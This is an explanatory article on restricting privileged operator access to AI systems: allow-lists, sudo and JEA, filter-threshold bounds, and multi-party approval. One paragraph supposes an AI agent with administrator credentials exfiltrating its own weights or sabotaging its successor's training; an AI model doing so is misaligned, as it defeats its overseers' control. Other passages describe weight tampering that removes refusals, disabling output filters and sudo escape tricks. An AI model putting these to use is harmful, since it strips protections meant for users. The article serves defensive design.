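# Restricting privileged operator access to AI systems and their safety-relevant state

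## What can an operator change in an AI system, and who must be guarded against?

Restricting privileged access is the part of computer security that deals with people who already have legitimate access. An operator is a person, company or program that runs a system and holds administrative powers over it. While a chatbot's users can type questions into it, its operators can replace the model, rewrite its instructions, switch off the filter that screens its answers, and delete the record of these changes. Somebody needs most of these powers, because models need updates and machines fail. The aim is to give operators enough power to do that work without letting any of them make the system unsafe alone and unobserved.

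Operators act through privileged interfaces, meaning any channel that gives administrative power. Examples include a command line open to root (an operating system's unrestricted administrator account), the management API that a cloud customer's staff use to create and delete machines, a debug port on a circuit board, and the program that installs new firmware.

### The layers of an AI service

A chatbot on rented cloud machines depends on several layers of software and hardware. The top layer is the application settings, which specify the model to load, the standing instructions to give it (the system prompt), and how strictly to filter its answers. The programs that read these settings run on an operating system, which controls which programs may open which files. The operating system usually runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The next layer down is the hypervisor, the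 software that runs virtual machines and can normally read their memory. Below the hypervisor is firmware, low-level code stored in a device to start and configure it before the operating system runs. The bottom layer is the physical machine, with its processors, its memory, and the AI accelerators (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic. Server boards commonly also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is off.

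Control of a lower layer normally gives control of everything above it. Suppose an output filter gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8, and some operators want it to block nothing. Operators with access to the settings can change 0.8 to 1. Operators with root but no access to the settings can edit the file that holds the number, or replace the filter with a program that always returns zero. Hypervisor administrators don't need an account on the virtual machine, because they can find the number in its memory and overwrite it. Someone who controls the firmware can start an altered hypervisor, and someone with physical possession of the machine can replace the chip that holds the firmware.

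The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, writes in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* that "security is only as strong as the layers below it". In ordinary computers, according to Garcia-Tobin and Knight's *Elevating Security with Arm CCA*, only the operating system and the hypervisor can configure the hardware, and the operating system sets permissions for each user. But the most privileged users often escape those permissions, and can read all of memory and replace system programs. In the cloud, those users work for the provider. Customers can encrypt data on disk and on the network, but the provider can still read the memory of a running virtual machine without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. For a language model, that memory holds nearly everything of value.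 *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the user's prompt, the generated text and the model itself, all unencrypted in the host's memory and on the links between chips.

A hypervisor can normally look inside the virtual machines it runs. Confidential virtual machines are an exception, because the processor encrypts their memory and guards it against the host's administrator. The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time they get, but defenders can no longer use it to look for intruders inside them. *RealmEye* (2026) describes an intruder who installs a rootkit (software that subverts the operating system from within), copies the model, tampers with its results and hides the traces. In an ordinary virtual machine, a monitor in the hypervisor might have caught this.

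An operator can also bypass the stack through management software such as Kubernetes, which large services use to start and supervise their programs. *EnclaveX* (2026) assumes an attacker who, as administrator of that software, can run a command inside a confidential virtual machine. Encrypting the machine's memory does not stop this attacker, because the management interface gives them access from inside.

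### What is worth protecting

Safety-relevant state is data, in storage or in a running system, that can make an AI system less safe if changed. The table lists the main kinds. An AI agent, in the fourth row, is a program in which a model uses tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages.

| State | Who can normally change it | Layer | What a hostile change would do |
|---|---|---|---|
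| Weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's behaviour) | Training engineers; anyone who can write to the store of finished models; root on the serving machine | Operating system and its storage | Remove the model's refusals, or plant a hidden behaviour |
| System prompt | Product staff with access to the settings | Application | Steer every conversation at once |
| Output filter and threshold | Safety and product engineers; root | Application, operating system | Let dangerous answers through while the model stays the same |
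| Agent permissions and stored memory | Account administrators; for memory, often the agent too | Application | Open new systems to the agent, or feed it false notes that it later acts on |
| Logs | System administrators; root | Operating system, or a separate log server | Erase the trace of any other change |
| Keys (secrets that decrypt data or sign software) | Administrators of the key service | Application, or dedicated hardware | Unlock encrypted weights, or make altered software pass as genuine |
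| Firmware | Anyone with access to the firmware updater or the management controller; the manufacturer | Firmware | Control everything that starts later, and survive a fresh installation of the operating system |

The best measurements concern the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models whose weights anyone can download, five of them with added defences against tampering. Most of the attacks retrain the model briefly on new examples; one disturbs its internal representations while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Every model gave way to at least one attack, with a worst result above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly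 a model complies with harmful requests. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the results do not carry over directly, but an operator who can write to a commercial model's weights has the same kind of access as the attacker in these tests.

Filters on a model's input and output are a separate obstacle, but they protect only the system they are installed on. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) accepts that they are useful in a running service but notes that they cannot prevent anyone from changing the weights. An operator who copies the weights to another machine can run the model without the filters. Changing the system prompt takes even less skill because it is plain text, and an employee of the developer xAI changed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok that way in 2025.

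Logs deserve more care than their place in the table suggests, because they are needed to detect changes to every other item in it. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces a rule from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute. The rule lets only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging. The stated reason is that administrators under audit can stop the recording or edit the records. Related rules, listed by Open Security Architecture, call for media that nobody can overwrite, storage on a physically separate system, and two people to agree before anyone moves or deletes a log.

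### A copied model and an altered one

Security engineers separate confidentiality, which keeps information secret, from integrity, which keeps it unaltered. When someone copies a model, confidentiality is lost. The original works as before, but the developer loses control over what the copy does elsewhere. Altering a model violates its integrity and harms the people who go on trusting it. The two threats also need different defences, because a digital signature reveals that a file has changed but does nothing to stop copying.

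Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that integrity gets too little attention because tampering, unlike theft of weights, has no detailed defensive framework. They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage can require only small changes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped up to eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, and showed that such flips can cut a model's accuracy by up to 80% without any data leaving the machine.

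Ordinary testing reveals damage on that scale, so Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights than about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and swapping it in for the real one. The *TamperBench* results support this concern, because those attacks removed refusals while general ability stayed within 10% of its starting point. A check for lost ability alone could easily pass the altered model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing each saved version of the weights and verifying the signature at every later stage. This works as long as the attacker does not also control the signing key, so keys have their own row in the table.

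### Operators who may not deserve trust

Carelessness is the first threat to guard against, if only because it needs no motive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) sets out the standard US government definition of insider risk, which covers harm that someone does with authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". Hossain and colleagues treat accidental tampering as a separate category, in which a developer retrains a model for some harmless purpose and weakens its refusals in the process. Giving employees narrower tools helps guard against such mistakes, whereas background checks do not.

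A malicious insider has the same access but intends harm, and also knows where monitoring is weak. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access among the main threats inside AI companies, and adds that internal AI models increase the damage they can do. Banerjee and Aarne rate an insider attack on integrity as moderately likely, with criminal penalties as some deterrent, but this rating is a judgement that isn't based on a count of incidents.

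An intruder using an employee's credentials looks the same to the system as the employee does. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a case where stolen credentials give access to the model registry, the store from which a company puts models into service. The intruder can download weights and system prompts, or promote an unapproved "shadow" model to production. The paper suggests monitoring for unusually large downloads, unusual model promotions, and a jump in outgoing traffic soon after someone reads the registry. These signs appear only once the theft is under way, so the extent of the damage depends on the stolen account's permissions. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers on integrity, and the routes they list include network intrusion and recruiting insiders.

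*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) treats the cloud provider, its hypervisor software and its rogue administrators as a single threat that can extract prompts or weights from raw memory. ANSSI points out that a malicious administrator can also change a customer's program before it starts, which compromises the program's integrity and is harder for the customer to notice.

The hardware's owner can go further by attaching probes to the memory chips and the wiring between components. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that physical probing or a firmware bypass can recover readable weights from an accelerator's memory even when its confidential-computing protections are on. The hardware's owner is often the cloud provider, but when a developer installs its model in a customer's own data centre, the customer holds the machine. ANSSI also includes the manufacturer among those to guard against, which may hold copies of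 the secret keys built into the chips.

The developer's leadership is hard to guard against because the security staff work for it. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the review that follows. They are concerned that an executive could secretly train a very capable model to be loyal to one person. Junior engineers on the training team have more direct access to the weights and attract less notice, so monitoring only executives or only junior staff would leave a gap.

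Finally, the operator may be an AI agent with administrator credentials. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that such an agent already fits the definition of insider risk, because it has authorised access and can do harm, and the definition does not require malice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the examples of a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages the training of its successor. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what AI security most needs. The experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and confidential computing fourth. One of the paper's authors co-founded a firm that develops oversight tools for agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on agents suit that firm's product.

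### Principles that predate AI

The basic rules for limiting all these parties come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles. Two of them recur throughout later work. One of these, least privilege, gives each user or program only the powers its task needs. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and leaves fewer programs to inspect when something goes wrong.

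The other is refusal by default, which means that a system should refuse any operation that isn't on a list of permitted ones, called an allow-list. Mistakes in an allow-list are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of forbidden operations. If the designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, nobody complains and the gap stays open until somebody uses it.

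Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that require two keys, held by different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. The modern form is multi-party approval, in which an action takes effect only when two or more authorised people agree. Such rules are hard to follow in an emergency, so most organisations keep some form of break-glass access, which bypasses normal limits in an emergency and leaves a record for review.

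A customer has to rely on the trusted computing base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the provider's hypervisor and firmware. A flaw in any part can break the guarantee, so designers try to make the trusted computing base small.

Attestation is a signed report from hardware stating which software and firmware a machine has loaded. A customer compares the report with the software and firmware they expect, and sends the keys that unlock the data only if the two match. The report does not show that the software is free of flaws.

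None of this removes the last administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder showed why by asking whether a certain person can read a file. To answer, one must ask whether that person can change the file's permissions, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on up to a first set of permissions that nothing above it controls. An AI service has the same chain, and its top may be a cloud account, a signing key or a locked room. Even where encryption denies the infrastructure's owner access to the data, *EnclaveX* does not try to stop that owner from switching the service off, since anyone who controls the machine can do so trivially.

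Saltzer and Schroeder objected less to such authority than to its unchecked use. They described rules that could require recording who makes a change, delaying the change for a day, waiting until a second person requests the same change, or waiting for a signal from a designated outsider, much as the police wait for a warrant. Some party always keeps the final power to change the system, but a designer can choose which party that is and who will be able to see the power used.

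## How is an administrative interface reduced to what the job needs?

Most administrative work needs only a small part of root's power. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, observes that staff who manage production machines mostly do well-defined jobs such as installing a package or restarting a program. Yet the usual tool for these jobs is a shell, a program that runs whatever commands a person types. Someone who opens a root shell to restart a chatbot can also copy its weights or delete its logs.

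Barrett and colleagues use the term API for all the ways to query or change a system's state, which makes a shell a very large API. They recommend replacing it with small functional APIs that each do one thing, so that an engineer can have permission to restart a program without also having permission to replace it. Small APIs also make logs more informative. An entry recording that someone installed a configuration file with a certain hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) describes the whole action, while an entry recording that someone opened a shell doesn't show what they did in it. Some tools record the commands typed in a shell, but a knowledgeable insider can easily evade them.

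### Forbidden commands and permitted ones

Giving administrators a full shell and forbidding only the dangerous commands is a weak restriction because they can often get around it. The program sudo, which lets ordinary users run chosen commands as root, supports rules that permit everything except commands marked with an exclamation mark. In an example from Debian's sudo manual, a user named bill may run anything except shells and `su`, the command for switching to another account. Bill can still get a shell by copying one to a file with a different name and running the copy, or by starting one from inside a text editor, which the rule permits. The manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best". A security baseline from ATO Pathways bans them but includes no automatic fix, because someone has to work out which commands the user needs.

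Blocking more programs by name does not prevent an effect such as a disabled filter, because anyone with a shell can write a new program that has the same effect. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would disable the filter.

The designer of an allow-list has to understand only the operations on it. This is manageable if the operations are small and typed, meaning that each parameter has a stated kind and range, such as one name out of twelve or a number between two bounds. An allow-list that permits "run a shell" is no better than no list, even if it has no other entries.

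### Five ways to deliver a configuration file

Barrett and colleagues consider an automated program that has to deliver a new configuration file to a set of web servers. The same problem arises for inference servers, which run a trained model to answer requests. Barrett and colleagues rate the options as follows, treating the two kinds of custom receiver as one.

| Method | Size of interface | Already in place? | Complexity | Ability to scale | Ease of auditing | Can express least privilege |
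|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shell over SSH | Large | Likely | High | Moderate | Poor | Poor |
| Software update system | Varies | Yes | High | Moderate, but reusable | Good | Varies |
| SSH forced command | Small | Unlikely | Low | Difficult | Good | Good |
| Custom receiver over HTTP | Small | Unlikely | Medium | Moderate | Good | Good |

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine over an encrypted connection. Automation is commonly given an open SSH shell because this takes little new code. But the automation can then stop the web server permanently, start another program in its place, or read any data the account can read. A bug in the automation can take down every server at once, and anyone who steals its credentials controls all of them.

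The second method packages the configuration like a new release of the software, so any work on signatures or gradual release benefits both the software and the configuration. But the two sometimes need to be released at different speeds. A list of blocked internet addresses should reach every server as fast as is safe, and rebuilding the whole package for each new address may be too slow or disruptive.

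A forced command restricts an SSH key to running one program. In *Safely restrict commands through SSH* (Solène, 2018), the administrator creates an account without a password, so that nobody can log in the ordinary way, and lists the user's public key in `authorized_keys` with the one command that key may run. In the web server example, the command is a short script that reads a configuration file from the connection, checks that it makes sense and restarts the server. The method gets awkward with dozens of different tasks, each with its own key and script.

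The remaining two methods use a custom receiver, a small program that accepts only a configuration. Engineers can run it beside the web server, which adds another program to maintain, or build it into the server itself. Barrett and colleagues say the built-in version is close to how Google manages its own configuration.

A narrow interface can still deliver a harmful configuration, such as a well-formed file that sets an AI service's filter threshold to 1. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a separate system sign the configuration, so that an intruder who takes over the delivery program can't write a new one. They also suggest a rate limiter that issues a signed token for each server in the rollout, which can stop a faulty rollout from reaching every server at once. Because the limiter is separate from the delivery program, a bug in one is unlikely to affect the other.

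### sudo and Just Enough Administration

Sudo can give an operator a root shell through a program that looks harmless. Many editors, mail programs and pagers (which show a long file one screen at a time) let the user start a shell. If sudo started the program as root, that shell also runs as root. Debian's manual says that so many programs have this feature that restricting users to programs without it "is often unworkable".

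Rules that restrict a command's arguments can also allow more than intended. Suppose a sudo rule lets operators run `cat /var/log/messages*` to print any log file whose name starts with `messages`. Since sudo compares the arguments as one string, the asterisk also matches a space and a second file name. An operator can therefore run `cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow` and print the system's password hashes. A pattern that excludes spaces prevents this.

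The sudo option `noexec` stops a permitted program from starting others, but an editor running as root can still overwrite any file, including the sudo rules file. For editing, the manual recommends `sudoedit`, which makes a temporary copy of one named file, opens it in an editor with the user's ordinary rights, and writes the result back. This restriction fails if the user can write to the directory that holds the file, because they can replace the file with a link to another one. Recent versions refuse by default to edit files in such directories.

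Just Enough Administration (JEA) is a feature of PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. A JEA session blocks anything its configuration doesn't explicitly allow, according to Microsoft's *Define role capabilities for a JEA endpoint*. An administrator lists the permitted commands in a role file and can also limit their parameters. In an example from Microsoft's *JEA Role Capabilities*, a user may run `Restart-Service` only on the name-lookup service and the print service.

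JEA has less control over older, separate programs. An employee who manages shared folders could list them with `net share`, but the same program, `net.exe`, can add that employee to the Administrators group. Microsoft recommends permitting `Get-SmbShare` instead, which also lists shared folders but has a much narrower scope.

Administrators can also write a custom function and expose only that. Microsoft (2015) describes an employee who had to copy finished code from one known place to another. The administrator wrote a script that made only that copy and gave the employee a single command to run it, which was easier than adjusting file permissions and general-purpose commands. Administrators need to write such functions carefully because the code inside them runs outside the session's restrictions. A function that passes the user's text to `Invoke-Expression`, which executes text as code,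 gives the user a general shell again. Restricting write access to the role files is just as important, because anyone who can edit them can grant themselves any command.

### Proxies that check each command

A company that doesn't want to rewrite hundreds of existing tools can put a proxy in front of its servers. The proxy is a program that receives each request, checks it and passes it on. Google built one called Tool Proxy for its command-line tools. An engineer who wants to stop a job on Borg, Google's system for running programs across many machines, types the usual command with the proxy's address in front. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. If the command is sensitive, it also waits for approval from a member of a second group. It then runs the command and returns the output. Except in emergencies, the servers refuse connections that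 bypass the proxy.

Google's sample policy restricts administrators to the Borg tool but lets them use any parameters once a colleague has approved, so nearly all the protection comes from the colleague's judgement. Barrett and colleagues point out that approvers can be more confident about what they are authorising when the request goes to a small functional API. The policy can also include tests that pair each command with its expected verdict, which helps catch mistakes in the rules.

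Proxies cost money to run, and Google runs several copies in case one fails. They are also attractive targets for attackers. To limit what an intruder could do with a proxy, Google has it act with the identity of the person who sent the request, so it has no broad privileges of its own.

### Sequences of permitted calls

All these tools check each request as it arrives, but the designer needs to know everything an operator can bring about over a week of requests. Formally, let *G* be the set of good states, for instance every state in which the filter blocks all answers with a risk score above 0.85. Let *P* be the set of permitted calls, each of which takes the system from one state to another. The interface preserves the safety property if, for every starting state *s* in *G* and every finite sequence of calls *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ from *P*, the final state *c*ₙ(…*c*₂(*c*₁(*s*))…) is also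 in *G*.

Nobody can try every sequence of calls, but a designer can check that each call takes every good state to a good state. If they all do, and the system starts in a good state, then any sequence of calls leaves it in a good state. The check must cover every good state, so it is not enough to look only at a call's arguments or to try the call only from the system's usual settings.

Google's engineers had the same problem with reboots, because a request to reboot a machine looks the same whether the rest of the fleet is healthy or half of it is already restarting. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes safety checks that check the current state before approving a change. One blocks attempts to stop a service that is configured to receive user traffic. Another coordinates requests from several systems so that they don't reboot a large part of the fleet at once. Since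 2009, Google has run a central service that checks changes against safety constraints. Its engineers credit it with preventing many outages but don't say how many.

*P* must also include everything the operator can do by any route. This is easy to get wrong in JEA, where a user with two roles gets the most permissive combination of them. If one role restricts the values of a parameter and another permits the same parameter without restriction, the restriction no longer applies. Grants that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. A user who gets `Remove-Item` from one role and file system access from another may be able to delete arbitrary files. If the designer fears that employees will cooperate, *P* has to cover the whole group's combined permissions.

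### A filter threshold that moves too far

An inference server might run the output filter from the previous section, which blocks any answer with a risk score above 0.80. The support staff have three jobs: restarting the server when it hangs, reading aggregate metrics such as the error rate, and adjusting the threshold when the filter blocks too many harmless answers. The first draft of their interface lets them change the threshold by at most 0.05 per call.

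Each call looks cautious, but ten of them can move the threshold by 0.5. Starting from 0.80, it takes only four to reach 1.00, where the filter blocks nothing. Limiting staff to one call a day would delay this until the fourth day. The rule needs absolute bounds, so a call that requests a new threshold *t*′ when the current one is *t* should succeed only if

0.70 ≤ *t*′ ≤ 0.85 and |*t*′ − *t*| ≤ 0.05.

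Every successful call now leaves the threshold between 0.70 and 0.85, and a refused call leaves it where it was. By the argument above, no sequence of these calls can take it out of that range. The upper bound protects the public from dangerous answers, while the lower one stops staff from making the service useless by blocking nearly everything. The limit on each step still helps to catch typing errors. The full allow-list could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

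| Call | Parameters | Conditions that the server enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `restart` | One server name from a fixed list | Load only signed weights, system prompt and filter; keep the current threshold; accept no traffic until the filter passes a test; restart one server at a time, at most three times an hour |
| `read_metrics` | One of four names: request count, error rate, median delay, share of answers blocked; one completed clock hour | Return totals over all customers; refuse if the hour had fewer than 100 requests |
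| `set_threshold` | A whole number of hundredths; the current value as the caller believes it to be; a ticket number | Accept only values from 70 to 85, at most 5 away from the current value; refuse if the caller's belief about the current value is wrong |
| Anything else | None | Refuse and log |

The interface is now small enough to test exhaustively. There are 16 possible current thresholds and 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 that a caller might request, so a test program can try all 1,616 pairs.

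Restricting the filter's threshold to whole numbers rules out "not a number", a special value in ordinary computer arithmetic with fractions. Any test of whether something is greater or less than this value comes out false. A check that refuses thresholds above 0.85 or below 0.70 would therefore accept it, and the filter would then block nothing, because no risk score would test as greater than the threshold. A check that accepts only values between 0.70 and 0.85 would refuse it. Allow-lists therefore have an advantage over lists of forbidden things even for a single parameter.

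The caller has to state the current value because two people may act at once. Suppose an interface instead let callers raise the threshold by 0.05, and two employees did so when it was 0.80. If the server checked both requests before carrying out either, both would pass and the threshold would end at 0.90. The server must check and change the value in one indivisible step. Sudo's `intercept` option, which checks commands that a permitted program tries to start, has a similar gap. According to Debian's manual, a user may be able to alter a command after the check and before it runs.

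Restarting needs its own conditions because a restart could undo the other conditions. If the server reloaded its threshold from a file that staff can edit, they could change the threshold without calling `set_threshold`. If it counted restarts only in its own memory, each restart would reset the count. The metrics call changes nothing on the server, but it could reveal information about a single customer. An operator who could choose which customers to include might request the number of blocked answers for all customers, then for all except one, and subtract to get that customer's number. Fixed totals over whole hours prevent that calculation.

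The interface can only preserve the property that its designer specified. A new version of the filter might give the same answers lower scores, so a threshold of 0.85 would let more through. Safety engineers should therefore set the bounds again for each new version, through a channel that support staff cannot use.

### The cost of too much access and of too little

Czapiński and Wolafka illustrate the risk of broad access with a calculation. They assume that each service has 14 on-call engineers, so 100 services need 1,400 people with dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is just under 1.4% for a single team and about 75% (1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰) for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats the mistakes as independent, but the calculation shows why a practice that seems safe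 to each team can be unsafe for the company.

They also report on Google's Zero Touch Prod programme, under which every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route. To estimate its effect, Google's engineers set criteria for the outages that tighter controls could have affected, applied them to a sample of postmortems (the reviews that engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that the programme could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. Google's book gives the same 13% as a share of all the outages it evaluated, which may be a different base. Czapiński and Wolafka say the estimated savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme.

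This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company that built the system and depends on engineers' judgements about what would have happened otherwise. The programme also combined narrow interfaces with rate limits and safety checks, so the 13% can't be credited to narrow interfaces alone. Finally, the evidence concerns outages, which people notice, whereas a quietly weakened filter might never lead to a postmortem.

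Neither account gives a matching figure for outages that lasted longer because an engineer lacked a command or had to wait for approval, though such delays can clearly happen. An error in sudo's rules file can make older versions refuse to run, which is serious when sudo is the only route to root. Microsoft warns that a role with too few commands keeps people from doing their jobs. Barrett and colleagues write that staff who lack a proper place to run tests will run them in production and get around the controls. Course notes from MIT recommend treating least privilege as a design goal that is hard to reach, since following it strictly is often burdensome.

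Administrators' more basic objection is that unforeseen faults need commands that nobody thought to put on the allow-list. On the inference server above, a faulty driver might corrupt one accelerator's memory so that the model produces nonsense. Restarting might not fix it, and no other command on the list would help find the cause. Barrett and colleagues accept this objection, writing that bad changes can happen in an unlimited number of ways, so predefined tools may lack the steps to reverse one. For such cases they suggest a closely monitored intermediate machine, where the administrator can reach only the servers involved and a colleague may have to approve each command.

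The objection justifies shell access in an emergency but not for everyday work. How often staff use the emergency route also shows whether the allow-list is too short. Barrett and colleagues describe teams that meet regularly to review the past week's break-glass sessions. When the same task keeps appearing, the teams treat this as a sign that the normal interface needs a new, safer operation.

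## Who approves exceptions, emergencies and updates?

Operators may need to bypass an allow-list to fix an unforeseen fault, and eventually someone will have to replace the software that enforces the list. In both cases, the protection depends on who can approve the exception and how much they know when they approve it.

### Access for one task

Temporary access is a permission that ends by itself. An engineer who has to find out why an inference server is producing nonsense might get root on that server for an hour, in five steps:

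1. **Request.** The engineer names the server, the power needed and the ticket that describes the fault.
2. **Check.** The access system confirms that the ticket is open, concerns that server and belongs to that engineer. Barrett and colleagues call this a structured justification. It stops people from typing a random number into a box marked "reason".
3. **Grant.** The system issues a credential that works only on that server.
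4. **Expiry.** After an hour, the credential stops working and the system closes any session that the engineer opened with it. Otherwise a shell opened in the last minute could stay open for days.
5. **Review.** Somebody compares the log with the ticket.

If the engineer has root only for the two hours it is needed in a 720-hour month, the account has root access about 0.3% of the time. This helps against a thief who steals the password, because it usually won't give them root. It helps less against a thief who can file a convincing request, and hardly at all against a malicious engineer with a real ticket, who needs only seconds to copy a key, so those two cases call for a second person.

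### Two approvers out of five

Some AI developers use multi-party approval for access to their weights. *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a version that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers its customers. The customer names a team of approvers and a threshold, such as two of five. When somebody attempts a protected operation, AWS holds it as pending and emails the approvers, who can read the details in a separate portal. Once enough approvers agree, AWS carries out the operation with the requester's own permissions, so approval doesn't give the requester any new ones. No response counts as a rejection, and the request expires after 24 hours. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, since an administrator could otherwise add people who would approve the administrator's requests.

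The benefit is easy to calculate if the approvers are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 0.01 chance of controlling any one of them, whether by theft, bribery or deception. The chance of controlling two named approvers is 0.01² = 0.0001. If any two of five will do, the attacker has ten possible pairs, and the chance of controlling at least two people is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00098.

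The larger team is nearly ten times easier to subvert, but much easier to reach. If each person is available 60% of the time, two named approvers are both available only 36% of the time. At least two of five are available with probability

1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.91.

The weak assumption is that the attacker must compromise each approver independently. Suppose there is also a 0.001 chance that one event, such as a break-in at the company's login system, gives the attacker control of every approver at once. The probability for two named approvers then rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high. The table applies the same assumptions to other approval rules.

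| Approvals needed | Attacker obtains them, independent approvers | Attacker obtains them, with the shared cause | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.049 | 0.050 | 99% |
| Two named people | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 36% |
| Any two of five | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 91% |
| Any three of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 68% |
| All five | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010 | 8% |

Requiring three of five approvers instead of two cuts the independent risk about a hundredfold but only halves the total risk. Adding approvers cannot bring the total below 0.001. Past a certain point, a company reduces its risk more by removing what the approvers have in common than by adding more of them.

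The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how a shared cause can mislead several approvers at once. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The attackers tampered with the web interface that all of them used. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the request gave the attackers control of the wallet, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers didn't verify the full details on their separate signing devices. Rivas and colleagues point out that the raw data was unreadable to a person, so the genuine and altered requests were easy to confuse.

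Barrett and colleagues find a similar weakness in large organisations, where all the approvers tend to use the same centrally managed workstations. They suggest that the requester also confirm risky operations on a phone with tighter security. This protects against an attacker who controls the workstations, but not against a malicious requester, who would confirm on the phone too. Requiring both phone confirmation and a second person's approval addresses most of both threats.

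### Approvals that expire, and keys that get lost

Approvals also need an end date, as the trading platform Drift learned on 1 April 2026. Any two members of its five-person council could use its administrative powers with immediate effect. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec, concludes that an attacker induced two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, probably through misleading requests.

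Ordinary transactions on Drift's blockchain expire about 90 seconds after signing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, but the attacker's transactions used a feature that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, which made the signatures the attacker had collected useless, but the attacker had new ones within three days. The attacker then waited for a quiet moment, took control with two transactions, and removed about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

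BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke, and a mandatory delay before high-privilege changes take effect. If approvals had expired after 24 hours, as AWS's do, the attacker would have needed both signatures within a day. A delay would have given the other three members a chance to notice.

A rule can also fail by being so strict that nobody can act. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran an election in which three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the results required all three parts. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, relays the association's announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost a key. Nobody could decrypt the results. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would rerun the election and require only two of the three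 parts.

If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails about 3% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 0.03%. But the two-of-three rule lets two dishonest trustees read the votes together, which the original design was meant to prevent. AWS has similar guidance for any customer, including those running AI services. It requires at least three approvers and recommends a threshold below the total. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announces a test request that checks whether approvers still respond, which AWS recommends running every 90 days.

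### Approvers who don't read

The calculations above assume that an honest approver always refuses a harmful request. The evidence on this is discouraging, including in medicine, which has used double-checks for decades. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital, where the rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. Only 1.0% of the required checks were independent, and in 92.5% the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

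Required double-checks by nurses were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though a moderate benefit remains possible. When nurses chose to double-check without a rule, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but they may have done so when they were already being careful. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average.

Approving computer commands may be worse because the requests arrive so quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people supervising the company's AI programming agent, which asks permission before running certain commands. The experimenters hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about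 5% after 50 or more requests.

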